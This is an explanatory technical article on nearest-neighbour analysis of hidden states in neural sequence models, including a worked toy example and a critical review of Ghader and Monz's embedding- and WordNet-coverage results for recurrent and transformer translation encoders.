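# Nearest-neighbour analysis of hidden states in neural sequence models

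## Hidden states, embeddings and how neighbours are ranked

Nearest-neighbour analysis of hidden states is a method for studying what the internal vectors of a neural network encode. A network that processes text first turns each word into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for the word that also depends on the words around it. To learn what one of these later vectors encodes, a researcher can find the vectors closest to it and note which words they belong to. If the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river lies close to vectors for "shore" and "embankment", it probably encodes the riverside meaning. If its neighbours are the same words that lie near "bank" before the network takes context into account, the context seems to have changed little, at least by this measure. Researchers have applied the method to translation systems, language models,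 and models that take in images or speech.

### From tokens to hidden states

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each number identifies a row in the embedding table, a matrix with one row for every entry in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's input embedding. Training sets the values in the table, which then stay fixed, so "bat" has the same embedding in a sentence about baseball as in one about caves.

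Context enters in the layers above the table. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, and the vector that a layer puts out for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. Older and newer networks bring in context differently. A recurrent network works through the sentence one word at a time and updates a running vector at each step, so everything it retains from earlier words has to fit into a vector of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions together and mixes them by attention. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to introduce the idea, the attention output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the earlier ones,

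$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} x_j ,$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger the more similar $x_j$ is to $x_i$. Models that process a whole sentence at once, such as the encoder of a translation system, let the sum run over later words too. After such mixing the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and an occurrence is one use of that word in a sentence. The embedding table holds one vector for each type, while the model computes a hidden state for each occurrence at every layer. A word that appears a hundred times in a corpus therefore has one embedding and, at any given layer, a hundred hidden states.

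Words that span several tokens complicate this. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study that matched brain recordings to vectors from the language model Llama 3.1, mentions "corkscrew", which the model's tokenizer splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". The researchers used the vector of the last piece. In higher layers, that vector incorporates the pieces and words before it, but at the input it is only the embedding of "crew", so its neighbours there would not reflect the meaning of "corkscrew".

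### Measuring closeness

Two measures of closeness are common. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

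$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors, but cosine similarity does not. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so the two measures rank neighbours in the same order, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out for word vectors. Hidden states do not in general have length 1, but most work on them uses cosine anyway. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) complain that geometric studies of language models have commonly ignored length without much thought. Cosine can also be misleading when a few dimensions with very large values dominate the dot product.

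To find a vector's nearest neighbours under a given measure, the researcher fixes a reference pool (the set of vectors to search), scores every vector in the pool against the chosen one, and keeps the $k$ closest, in order. The list excludes the chosen vector because it would always come first.

### A worked example

This example uses a language of six invented words and a model whose vectors have two dimensions. Each word has an input embedding and one hidden state, taken from a single sentence.

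| Word | Input embedding | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| wug | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| dax | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| fep | (5, 12) | (0, 5) |
| blick | (0, 5) | (−3, 4) |
| toma | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| zib | (−4, 3) | (12, 5) |

Ranking the neighbours of "wug" by embedding means comparing its embedding, (3, 4), with the other five. Its cosine with the embedding of "fep", (5, 12), is (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. Ranking the neighbours by hidden state means comparing the hidden state of "wug", (4, 3), with the other five hidden states.

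| Rank | Neighbours of "wug" by embedding | Neighbours of "wug" by hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fep (0.97) | zib (0.97) |
| 2 | dax (0.96) | dax (0.96) |
| 3 | blick (0.80) | toma (0.80) |
| 4 | toma (0.60) | fep (0.60) |
| 5 | zib (0.00) | blick (0.00) |

With $k = 2$, the embedding's neighbours are "fep" and "dax", and the hidden state's are "zib" and "dax". Half of the hidden state's neighbours also appear in the embedding's list, a share known as embedding coverage. In this sentence, "wug" has moved away from "fep" and towards "zib", but "dax" is still a neighbour.

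The toy results also depend heavily on the distance measure and on $k$. By Euclidean distance, the embedding list begins with "dax" (1.41) and "blick" (3.16), while "fep", first by cosine, comes last (8.25) because its vector is so long. The overlap is one third at $k = 3$, three quarters at $k = 4$, and necessarily complete at $k = 5$, where both lists contain every other word. Two random lists of length $k$ from a pool of $N$ candidates share a fraction $k/N$ on average. Here that is already 40% at $k = 2$, so an observed overlap of one half is weak evidence that the lists are related. Real pools are far larger, and chance overlap in them is usually close to zero.

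### Separate lists and direct search

The example built one list of neighbours among embeddings and another among hidden states, then compared the words on them. Ghader and Monz (2019) did the same in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, and they stress that they never computed a cosine between an embedding and a hidden state. Lin and Smith (2019), in *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap*, used the same logic to compare whole systems for turning sentences into vectors. For each query sentence, they found the $k$ nearest sentences under each system and divided the number of sentences that appeared on both lists by $k$. They then averaged the results over the queries.

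A direct search looks for a hidden state's nearest neighbours in the embedding table instead of the hidden-state list. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) call this EmbeddingLens in *LATENTLENS*. The method scores the hidden state against every row of the table by cosine similarity, selects the top $k$ rows, and returns their vocabulary entries as a description. The related LogitLens scores the hidden state against the model's output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into predictions of the next token.

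People often confuse the two designs, which can give very different results. In the toy language, a direct search from wug's hidden state (4, 3) returns "dax" with a cosine of 1.00, then "wug" with 0.96 and "fep" with 0.86. The word "zib", which ranked first in the comparison among hidden states, comes last with −0.28.

Direct search assumes that a direction means the same thing in both spaces. If all six hidden states are rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise around the origin, the angles and distances among them stay the same, so the separate list for "wug" still begins "zib, dax". But wug's hidden state is now at (−3, 4), and a direct search from there returns "zib" (0.96) and "blick" (0.80), while the cosine for "dax" drops to zero. Separate lists also work when hidden states and embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, in which case no cosine between them exists. In the recurrent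 model that Ghader and Monz studied, for example, the embeddings had 512 dimensions and the hidden states had 1,024.

The assumption has some support in a transformer. Jurafsky and Martin describe each token's path through the layers as a stream that starts with the token's embedding and keeps the same number of dimensions throughout, with each component adding its output to the stream. The embedding is therefore one term in the sum that makes up the hidden state. This makes the comparison possible, and perhaps reasonable in the early layers, but the other terms may come to outweigh the embedding, and they need not point towards the rows of the embedding table. Krojer and colleagues consider it unclear whether the input or the output embeddings are the natural comparison for a hidden state, and they propose searching among other hidden states instead. Direct search is useful because it works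 even where there is no list of embedding neighbours to compare against. An image patch, for example, has no entry in the vocabulary, so there is no word embedding whose neighbours could be compared with those of its hidden state.

### Where the practice comes from

Neighbour lists began as a way to inspect word embeddings. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) printed the ten nearest words, by Euclidean distance, from the lookup table of a network trained to label who does what to whom in a sentence. The neighbours did not seem related in meaning. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) compared lists from their own vectors with lists from older ones. For "graffiti", an older set gave "cheesecake", "gossip" and "dioramas", while theirs gave "spray paint", a misspelling of "graffiti", and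 "taggers". They judged the improvement visible, and for this word it clearly is. The lists for "capitulate" are harder to compare. The older vectors gave "abdicate", "accede" and "rearm", and the new ones gave "capitulation", "capitulated" and "capitulating". Which list is better depends on whether one wants other verbs or other forms of the same verb.

Embeddings use one vector per word type to cover all of the word's senses, and this weakness motivates the step to hidden states. *Making Sense of Word Embeddings* (Pelevina, Arefyev and colleagues, 2017) lists neighbours of "table" that mix "tray", "basket" and "plate" with "diagram", "brackets" and "list". It also reports that a word's neighbours often belong to its dominant sense, even when the training text contains plenty of examples of the minor senses. Ghader and Monz cite both papers as their model. They reasoned that the hidden state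 of one occurrence should capture more of the sense in use, so differences between its neighbours and the embedding's would show what the encoder had added.

### How it differs from a probe

In 2019 the usual tool for such questions was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, and it is still widely used. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher generates a trained model's vectors for a set of annotated examples, trains a second model to map the vectors to the annotations, and reports how well it does. The simplest probe is linear, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as logits = $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and the logits are its scores for the possible answers. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language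 Models* (2026), for example, uses a logistic classifier to predict a yes-or-no label for a sentence from the hidden state at its last token.

A probe's good accuracy can mean that the hidden states encode the property, or that the probe learned the property from its training data. Belinkov reports a test in which researchers shuffle the labels so that only memorising can solve the task; non-linear probes tended to do well even then. Neighbour lists avoid this difficulty because making them doesn't involve training a probe. A probe can find only the property it was trained to find, such as tense, but a researcher can make neighbour lists without choosing a property first. The researcher must then decide what the ten words on a list have in common.

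Direct search is harder to distinguish from linear probing. Scoring a hidden state against every row of a fixed matrix is the same arithmetic as applying a linear probe with $W$ given in advance. Krojer and colleagues call EmbeddingLens and the LogitLens unsupervised versions of linear probing.

### Choices that every study makes

Any result of this kind depends on the layer. Ghader and Monz used the top layer of their transformer encoder. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* used layer 20 of 32, on the presumption that a language model's final layer represents the next token more than the current one. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared all layers except layer 0, the input embeddings, which they expected to reflect the word's surface identity more than its meaning in context.

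Studies nearly always rank neighbours by cosine distance, sometimes after a correction. For example, Schiekiera and colleagues first subtract the average vector of the vocabulary, because hidden states tend to cluster in a narrow range of directions.

Ghader and Monz use $k = 10$, Lin and Smith use 50, and Pelevina and colleagues use 200 in their word graphs. This variation may matter less than it seems for comparisons within one study. When Lin and Smith varied $k$ from 5 to 50, their ranking of system pairs by similarity hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.996 between settings. This result applies only to the ranking, and a coverage of 30% at $k = 10$ is still a different finding from 30% at $k = 200$.

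A neighbour list can contain only items from the reference pool. Schiekiera and colleagues searched among 5,000 frequent nouns, so their lists could not show that a noun's hidden state had drifted towards verbs. Lin and Smith's pool held about 8 million news sentences, so even their lowest overlap, 4%, was far above chance.

Finally, researchers have to choose whether to analyse word types or individual occurrences. Ghader and Monz made one list of neighbours per type for embeddings and one per occurrence for hidden states. Counting matches between such lists requires first converting the neighbouring occurrences back into words. In one set-up, Schiekiera and colleagues averaged a word's hidden states over 50 sentences. This gives a more stable vector that is easier to compare with an embedding, but it also blends the word's senses again, and separating them was much of the reason for looking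 at hidden states.

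## Translation encoders: how many embedding neighbours survive

Ghader and Monz introduced the comparison of neighbour lists to find out what a translation encoder adds to a word. The encoder is the half of a neural translation system that reads the source sentence and computes a hidden state for each token. The decoder then generates the translation from those states. Other researchers had already trained probes on encoder states and recovered tense, voice and parts of speech. Ghader and Monz instead used neighbour lists to compare two designs that handle context very differently.

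### The two encoders

Their recurrent model has two layers that read each sentence left to right and two that read it right to left. Each direction contributes half of the hidden state's 1,024 dimensions. Their transformer has six layers of 512 dimensions, and they used the hidden states of the top layer. They trained both designs on WMT15, a standard collection of parallel sentences, once for English to German and once for German to English. The analysis uses only the source side, so the English-German models supply hidden states for English words and the German-English models supply them for German words. The transformers scored 1.3 to 2.3 points higher than the recurrent models in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on four annual test sets.

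Before training, Ghader and Monz set aside 100,000 randomly chosen sentence pairs. They then ran the source sentences through the trained models and stored the hidden state of every token. For each token that occurred between 10 and 2,000 times in these sentences, they found the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The upper limit excludes very common words such as "the". Many tokens were pieces of longer words, and they gave each piece the part of speech of the whole word.

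### Two coverage scores

The first score is embedding coverage. Take the occurrence of word $w$ at position $j$ of sentence $i$. Let $N^H_{w_{i,j}}$ be the neighbour list of its hidden state, and let $N^E_w$ be the neighbour list of the word's embedding. Then

$$\text{embedding coverage} = \frac{|N^H_{w_{i,j}} \cap N^E_w|}{|N^H_{w_{i,j}}|} .$$

In the toy language above, where each word occurs once, $k = 2$ gives the following lists.

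| Word | Hidden-state neighbours | Embedding neighbours | Embedding coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| wug | zib, dax | fep, dax | 1/2 |
| dax | wug, zib | wug, fep | 1/2 |
| fep | dax, blick | wug, blick | 1/2 |
| blick | fep, dax | fep, wug | 1/2 |
| toma | zib, wug | dax, wug | 1/2 |
| zib | wug, toma | blick, fep | 0 |

The average over the six words is 2.5/6, or about 42%.

The second score replaces the embedding list with a dictionary of word relations. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes a database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms and links the sets to one another. Ghader and Monz collected a word's synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (broader terms, as "tree" is to "maple") and hyponyms (narrower terms) into one set, $R_w$, and computed

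$$\text{WordNet coverage} = \frac{|N^H_{w_{i,j}} \cap R_w|}{|N^H_{w_{i,j}}|} .$$

If a toy dictionary listed "zib" as the only relative of "wug", the WordNet coverage of "wug" would also be 1/2. The two scores count different neighbours in this example, but one neighbour can count towards both. For German, Ghader and Monz used GermaNet, a similar database, and also called the resulting score WordNet coverage.

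### Results by part of speech

The transformer has higher average coverage on both scores and in both languages.

| Source words | Embedding coverage, recurrent | Embedding coverage, transformer | WordNet coverage, recurrent | WordNet coverage, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, all | 18% | 37% | 24% | 67% |
| English verbs | 29% | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| English nouns | 14% | 38% | 19% | 65% |
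| English adjectives | 19% | 32% | 15% | 66% |
| English adverbs | 36% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| German, all | 24% | 33% | 51% | 74% |
| German verbs | 31% | 36% | 48% | 70% |
| German nouns | 19% | 31% | 28% | 63% |
| German adjectives | 31% | 36% | 60% | 81% |
| German adverbs | 48% | 38% | 23% | 35% |

In the recurrent English model, fewer than two of a hidden state's ten nearest neighbours also appear in the embedding's list of neighbours, compared with nearly four in the transformer.

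Ghader and Monz conclude that the transformer's hidden states keep more word meaning than the recurrent model's. They suggest that the transformer has a simpler path from each embedding to its hidden state, and that the recurrent model uses more of its capacity for other things. Syntax is their main candidate, because the recurrent model's neighbours resembled each other more in grammatical structure. They also say that nouns gain most from the change of architecture. This is true of embedding coverage in both languages, but of WordNet coverage only in German. In English, WordNet coverage rises 46 points for nouns, 51 for adjectives and 50 for adverbs. In German, embedding coverage rises only five points each for verbs and adjectives, and falls ten for adverbs.

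The explanation by a simpler path is plausible, but recurrence may not cause the difference. Residual connections give the embedding a shortcut to the top of a transformer, and recurrent models can have them too. Ghader and Monz left them out of their recurrent encoder because earlier work had found that they made such encoders perform worse. Their two models therefore differ in recurrence, residual connections, depth and hidden state size. A recurrent encoder with residual connections would have helped to separate these causes.

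Each model also has its own embeddings, so the two coverage figures for a language are based on different lists of embedding neighbours. The transformer's higher score could be partly because its embedding neighbourhoods are easier to preserve.

### Shared neighbours and shared information

Ghader and Monz describe the 18% and 24% in the recurrent model as the share of "the information encoded in the hidden states" that the embeddings already capture. Ghader (2020) repeats this in *An Empirical Analysis of Phrase-based and Neural Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis that extends the study, and also treats coverage as an estimate of how much of a hidden state's capacity is used to keep embedding information.

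Coverage can't support that reading. In the toy language, every word has a different hidden state, so anyone with the table can identify a word from its hidden state and look up its embedding. They can also start from the embedding and look up the hidden state. Each vector therefore completely determines the other, yet average coverage is 42% and "zib" scores zero. For transformer language models, there is also a proof that the input can be recovered from the hidden states.

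High coverage also doesn't show that the hidden state and the embedding contain the same information. An encoder could copy each embedding and append a small number that encodes the tense of the sentence. If the number is too small to reorder any neighbours, coverage stays at 100%, even though the hidden state contains information that the embedding lacks.

Neighbour overlap depends only on which vectors cross the edge of the neighbour list. In a list of ten, a word that slips from tenth place to eleventh counts as lost, just as a word that drops to last place does. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, for two models processing the same inputs and under certain assumptions about randomness, the expected number of replaced neighbours is close to the expected number that the second model moves across the edge of the list. Stretching all the distances without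 changing their order leaves the lists unchanged. They therefore rank neighbour overlap among the weaker criteria for saying that two models agree.

The embedding scores support the narrower claim that, for the same sentences and the same $k$, top-layer states and embeddings share more neighbours in the transformer than in the recurrent model.

### Chance level and ceiling

The chance overlap mentioned for the toy lists follows from a short calculation. With $V$ word types, each word has $V-1$ candidate neighbours. If the embedding list is a random choice of $k$ of them, each word on the hidden-state list has a probability of $k/(V-1)$ of being on it. The expected number of matches is therefore $k \times k/(V-1)$, and dividing by the length of the list gives

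$$\text{expected coverage by chance} = \frac{k}{V-1} .$$

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the same result for a general overlap score, which they use to compare vision models with language models. Their main experiment uses 1,024 image-caption pairs and $k = 10$, so chance overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

Ghader and Monz do not report a chance level. It would be 0.1% with $V = 10,000$ and 1% with $V = 1,000$, so even their lowest embedding coverage, 9% for nouns in the recurrent model's left-to-right states, is far above chance. In the toy language, chance coverage is 40%, so the average of 42% is no evidence that the hidden states preserve the embedding neighbourhoods.

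The formula sets a very low baseline because it assumes that every word is equally likely to appear on the random list. Nouns may have mostly nouns as neighbours in both spaces, and frequent words may have mostly frequent ones, so two lists can overlap because of word class or frequency alone. Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling the pairing between the two sets of vectors, and they warn that grouped data need a shuffle that preserves the groups. For translation encoders, one could pair each hidden-state list with the embedding list of another word of the same class and similar frequency. This baseline would probably be higher than 0.1%, though nobody has published it for these models.

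Coverage also depends on how much text is in the pool. Shi and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that overlap between vision and language models collapses when the evaluation set grows but $k$ does not. They attribute at least part of the fall to geometry, since ten neighbours span a shorter distance in a denser pool. In Ghader and Monz's design, adding sentences makes only the hidden-state pool denser, because the number of embeddings is fixed. The 18% therefore applies to 100,000 sentences and ten neighbours, and might be different with a million sentences.

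The highest overlap one could realistically expect is also unknown. Retraining with the same method can change neighbour lists. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures this instability with almost the same score, the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two embedding spaces. One example compares the lists for "international" in three spaces trained from different random starting values. If two training runs of one model give a word different neighbours, 100% is an unrealistic target for a hidden state. The overlap between the embedding lists of two separately trained translation models would give a rough idea of what to expect, but Ghader and Monz do not report this.

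Sensitivity to context further lowers the maximum possible coverage. Ghader and Monz plot the neighbours of two occurrences of "deregulation", and Ghader points out that the two lists have no neighbour in common. Both lists are compared with the same list of embedding neighbours. If the occurrences' neighbours are also all different words, each word on the embedding list can match only one occurrence, so average coverage cannot exceed 50%. With four such occurrences, the limit is 25%. An encoder that separated the uses of a word perfectly would have to score low, so low embedding coverage is poor evidence that an encoder has lost a word's meaning.

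### Other occurrences of the same word

A hidden state's neighbours are word occurrences, and some may be occurrences of the same word. In Ghader and Monz's illustration of their syntax measure, the first and tenth neighbours of an occurrence of "shots" are other occurrences of "shots", while the second is "screenshots". Ghader also notes that one occurrence of "deregulation" is the nearest neighbour of another. Every word in the study occurs at least ten times in the held-out text, so each occurrence has at least nine others of the same word that could appear in its neighbour list.

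Embedding coverage depends heavily on how the researcher counts neighbours that are further occurrences of the same word. Suppose the ten neighbours of "shots" were six further occurrences of "shots", two of "screenshots", one of "photos" and one of "goals", and that "screenshots" and "photos" were on the embedding list. Coverage is 30% if the six occurrences of "shots" count as misses, 75% (three out of four) if the researcher drops them, and 90% if they count as hits.

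Neither the paper nor the thesis specifies which rule applies. The formulas suggest a different rule for each score. An embedding's neighbour list normally leaves out the word itself, so the six occurrences would count as misses. But WordNet's synonym sets include it. In Miller's example, a user who asks for synonyms of the noun "leaf" gets three sets, "leaf, leafage, foliage", "leaf, folio" and "leaf" alone. A program that collects all the members would put "leaf" into $R_{\text{leaf}}$, and every neighbouring "leaf" would then raise WordNet coverage.

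Two results fit this possibility. The first is that WordNet covers 74% of the transformer's neighbours for English adverbs. According to Miller, WordNet gives adverbs only synonyms and antonyms, and only about 40% of all its words have any synonym. An adverb such as "rapidly" has few synonyms or antonyms to fill its neighbour list, but many other occurrences of the word could fill it.

The other is the spread of the scores. Ghader and Monz print a variance next to each average without giving a unit. The unit is probably neighbours squared, because the values would be too small as squared percentage points for scores that move in steps of ten. On that reading, WordNet coverage for English nouns in the transformer averages 6.5 neighbours, with a variance of 18. The maximum variance for scores between 0 and 10 with that average is $6.5 \times 3.5 = 22.75$, which occurs only if every list scores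 either 0 or 10. A variance of 18 therefore implies that many lists scored close to 0 or 10, as expected if repeated occurrences of a single word filled them.

That single word need not be the one under study. Ten occurrences of "speedily" around one of "rapidly" would also score 100%, and they would be good evidence of meaning. The question therefore remains unresolved, and it affects the main conclusion because, if same-word neighbours count as hits, a transformer could get a high WordNet score just by keeping the occurrences of each word close together. That would require it only to retain the word's identity, not to learn how the word relates to others. Recomputing both scores without same-word neighbours would resolve the question.

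### WordNet coverage against embedding coverage

In the thesis, Ghader writes that WordNet coverage "always trumps embedding coverage", and infers that hidden states encode lexical information beyond what the embeddings hold. However, the thesis's tables contain exceptions. In the recurrent model, embedding coverage is higher than WordNet coverage for English adjectives (19% against 15%), English adverbs (36% against 24%) and German adverbs (48% against 23%). It is also higher for German adverbs in the transformer (38% against 35%). Separate results for the recurrent model's two reading directions contain four more exceptions, again for adjectives and adverbs. The statement holds for verbs, nouns and the overall averages.

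The dictionaries probably account for some of this pattern. A noun in WordNet can have a long list of narrower terms, but an English adjective has only synonyms and antonyms to match against. By the same reasoning as before, a random neighbour counts as a hit with probability about $|R_w|/(V-1)$, so a word with fifty related words is twenty-five times as likely to get a hit by chance as a word with two.

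According to the University of Tübingen, which maintains GermaNet, it arranges adjectives in a hierarchy, so German adjectives have broader and narrower terms that English ones in WordNet lack. This may partly explain why the recurrent model's WordNet coverage for adjectives is 60% in German and 15% in English. GermaNet has no adverbs, yet Ghader and Monz report scores for them, possibly because many German adverbs, such as "schnell", have the same form as an adjective and so match an adjective entry. GermaNet also lists only base forms and relies on other software to reduce inflected words to them, a step Ghader and Monz don't mention.

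The German averages also look inconsistent with the figures for each word class. The recurrent model's overall WordNet coverage is 51%, but verbs, nouns and adverbs all score below that, and only adjectives, at 60%, score above it. If these four classes make up the total, nouns can be at most 28% of it, and even that would require all the remaining words to be adjectives, which is not true of German text. Words outside the four classes probably don't explain the average, because Ghader and Monz chose these classes as the ones available in WordNet. The transformer's 74% has the same problem. The English figures don't have this contradiction, so 24% against 67% is the safer comparison.

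Even in English, the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret. The transformer's WordNet coverage is 30 points higher than its embedding coverage, so at least three in ten of the hidden state's neighbours must be on WordNet's list but not on the embedding's. These could be related words that are not among the embedding's ten nearest. They could also be other occurrences of the same word, which WordNet would count and the embedding list would not.

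In any case, Ghader's inference also requires the share of each embedding's ten nearest neighbours that WordNet links to the word. Embedding coverage and WordNet coverage both describe the hidden state's neighbours, so comparing them cannot show whether hidden states match WordNet better than embeddings do. If the share for embeddings were also 67% in the English transformer, the encoder would have replaced some of a word's neighbours without making the list match WordNet any better. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports this share.

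## Translation encoders: syntax, reading direction and position

In the recurrent English encoder, embedding coverage is 18% and WordNet coverage is 24%, so at least 58% of a hidden state's neighbours are neither on the embedding's list nor linked to the word in WordNet. Ghader and Monz suspected that many of these neighbours were grammatically similar to the word. In the thesis, Ghader also considers whether they come from a similar place in the sentence.

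### Comparing phrases

Ghader and Monz ran a parser on the held-out sentences to divide each one into nested phrases and label them, for example as noun phrases. For every word, they took the smallest phrase containing it, along with any phrases nested inside, and masked the words so that only the structure counted. If the tokenizer had split a word, they gave each piece the whole word's phrase.

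They then compared the tree of each occurrence with the trees of its ten neighbours. For this they used PARSEVAL, a standard measure for grading a parser's output against a correct tree:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching phrases}}{\text{phrases in the neighbour's tree}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching phrases}}{\text{phrases in the word's own tree}} .$$

In the paper's example, the word is "shots" in a noun phrase consisting of an adjective, a noun and "shots", such as "long penalty shots". Its tenth neighbour is "shots" in a phrase like "very long shots", where "very long" forms its own adjective phrase. Both trees have a three-word noun phrase, but the neighbour's tree also has the adjective phrase, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1.

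The nearest neighbour of "shots" is harder to score. The neighbour's phrase has the same structure but with a determiner in front, as in "the long penalty shots". PARSEVAL normally compares two trees for the same sentence, so a phrase matches if it has the same label and covers the same words. Here the trees cover different phrases, often of different lengths, and Ghader and Monz do not explain how they matched them. This neighbour scores 1 if only the labels must match, but 0 if the phrases must also have the same length.

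| Average per pair | English, recurrent | English, transformer | German, recurrent | German, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (recall is the same) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Matching phrases | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Same part of speech | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Ghader and Monz conclude that the recurrent model uses more of the capacity of its hidden states to capture syntax, as far as PARSEVAL can measure it. The English scores support a difference between the models, but the German difference is tiny, and the scores are given without margins of error.

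The scores are also hard to interpret because neither the paper nor the thesis gives a baseline, the average score for random pairs of words. If random English pairs scored 0.30, the transformer's neighbours would have almost no syntactic similarity beyond chance; if they scored 0.05, both models' neighbours would have a lot. The baseline depends only on the parsed text, so it would be the same for both models and would not change their order. When Ghader plots the scores by position in the sentence, the two models' curves rise and fall in nearly the same places, which hints that the baseline may be substantial. Ghader suggests that words at some positions lie deeper in the tree and are harder for both models, but the same pattern would appear if some positions had more common phrase types, which match more often by chance.

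The English test may also measure less structure than its name implies. If "matching phrases" is an average count, dividing it by precision gives the average number of phrases in a tree, which is about 1.1 for English and 2.5 for German in both models. Most English trees would then contain a single phrase, and the test would mainly check whether two words are in the same kind of phrase. Larger trees are harder to match, which may partly explain the low German scores.

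The pieces of a split word have identical trees, and two words in the same phrase can too. A recurrent network computes each state from the one before, so nearby tokens may well have similar states. Ghader and Monz do not mention excluding nearest neighbours from the same sentence. If they kept them, some of the recurrent model's lead could come from matching words with others in their own phrase.

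### Agreement between subject and verb

Ghader and Monz note that their result is consistent with an earlier comparison by Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*. That paper tested whether models make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers call such a misleading noun an attractor.

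Tran and colleagues trained small models to predict either the next word or only whether the verb is singular or plural. LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in Ghader and Monz's encoder, beat transformers at both. Their lead grew with the number of attractors and the distance between subject and verb. In a second task, on logical relations between artificial sentences, the two designs performed about equally when trained on all lengths, but LSTMs did better on long sentences when trained on short ones.

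The agreement result has held up on the same dataset. In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) trained models to classify the verb as singular or plural. The LSTM was right 97.7% of the time and the transformer 95.4%. Averaged over groups of sentences with different numbers of attractors, so that rare hard cases count as much as easy ones, the scores were 92.8% and 71.7%. The transformer's average rose to 74.2% when it could use only earlier words, and to 80.6% when it also applied the same layer repeatedly, which suggests that recurrence itself helps. With next-word training, however, the gap was only about two points (94.0% against 91.9%).

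The advantage disappears in translation. In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested whether English-German systems gave a higher probability to a correct German translation than to one with the wrong verb number. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the transformer scored 97.1% and two recurrent systems scored 95.1% and 96.3%. The better recurrent system equalled or beat the transformer at distances of 13 words or more, so neither design clearly handled long distances better. Tang and colleagues then retrained the transformer and one recurrent system on about 135,000 sentence pairs, close to the amount of data in Tran and colleagues' study, and they still performed similarly. They also found that transformers were clearly better at choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, which fits transformers' higher WordNet coverage.

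Large transformers can learn agreement well. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) tested BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words, and it scored 96% or 97% on sentences with one to four attractors. Goldberg warns against comparing this result directly with those of earlier LSTMs, because BERT had more training text and could use the words after the verb. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019), however, two transformers with more parameters and far more training text did no better than LSTMs in seven of ten agreement conditions.

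Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BabyHGRN*, made a more even comparison by training models of 300 to 360 million parameters on the same 10 million words. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. The LSTM scored 62.3%, the transformer 62.6%, and HGRN2, a newer recurrent design, 67.1%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies of transformers, found median scores above 85% in every agreement category of BLiMP, but it excluded recurrent models and so cannot show which design is better.

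Tran and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold for small models trained on that agreement task, not for recurrent networks in general. It also only weakly supports the neighbour result, because a component too small to change a hidden state's neighbours could still make the model choose "are" over "is".

### The forward and backward layers

Ghader and Monz also computed neighbours separately for the forward and backward halves of the recurrent hidden state, and Ghader added the tree scores. In the English results below, "joined" means the whole hidden state.

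| Measure | Forward (left to right) | Backward (right to left) | Joined | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding coverage | 12% | 24% | 18% | 37% |
| WordNet coverage | 18% | 29% | 24% | 67% |
| Tree precision | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Same part of speech | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The backward half has higher coverage for verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. Ghader infers that the backward layer keeps more word meaning, while the forward layer captures more context and syntax.

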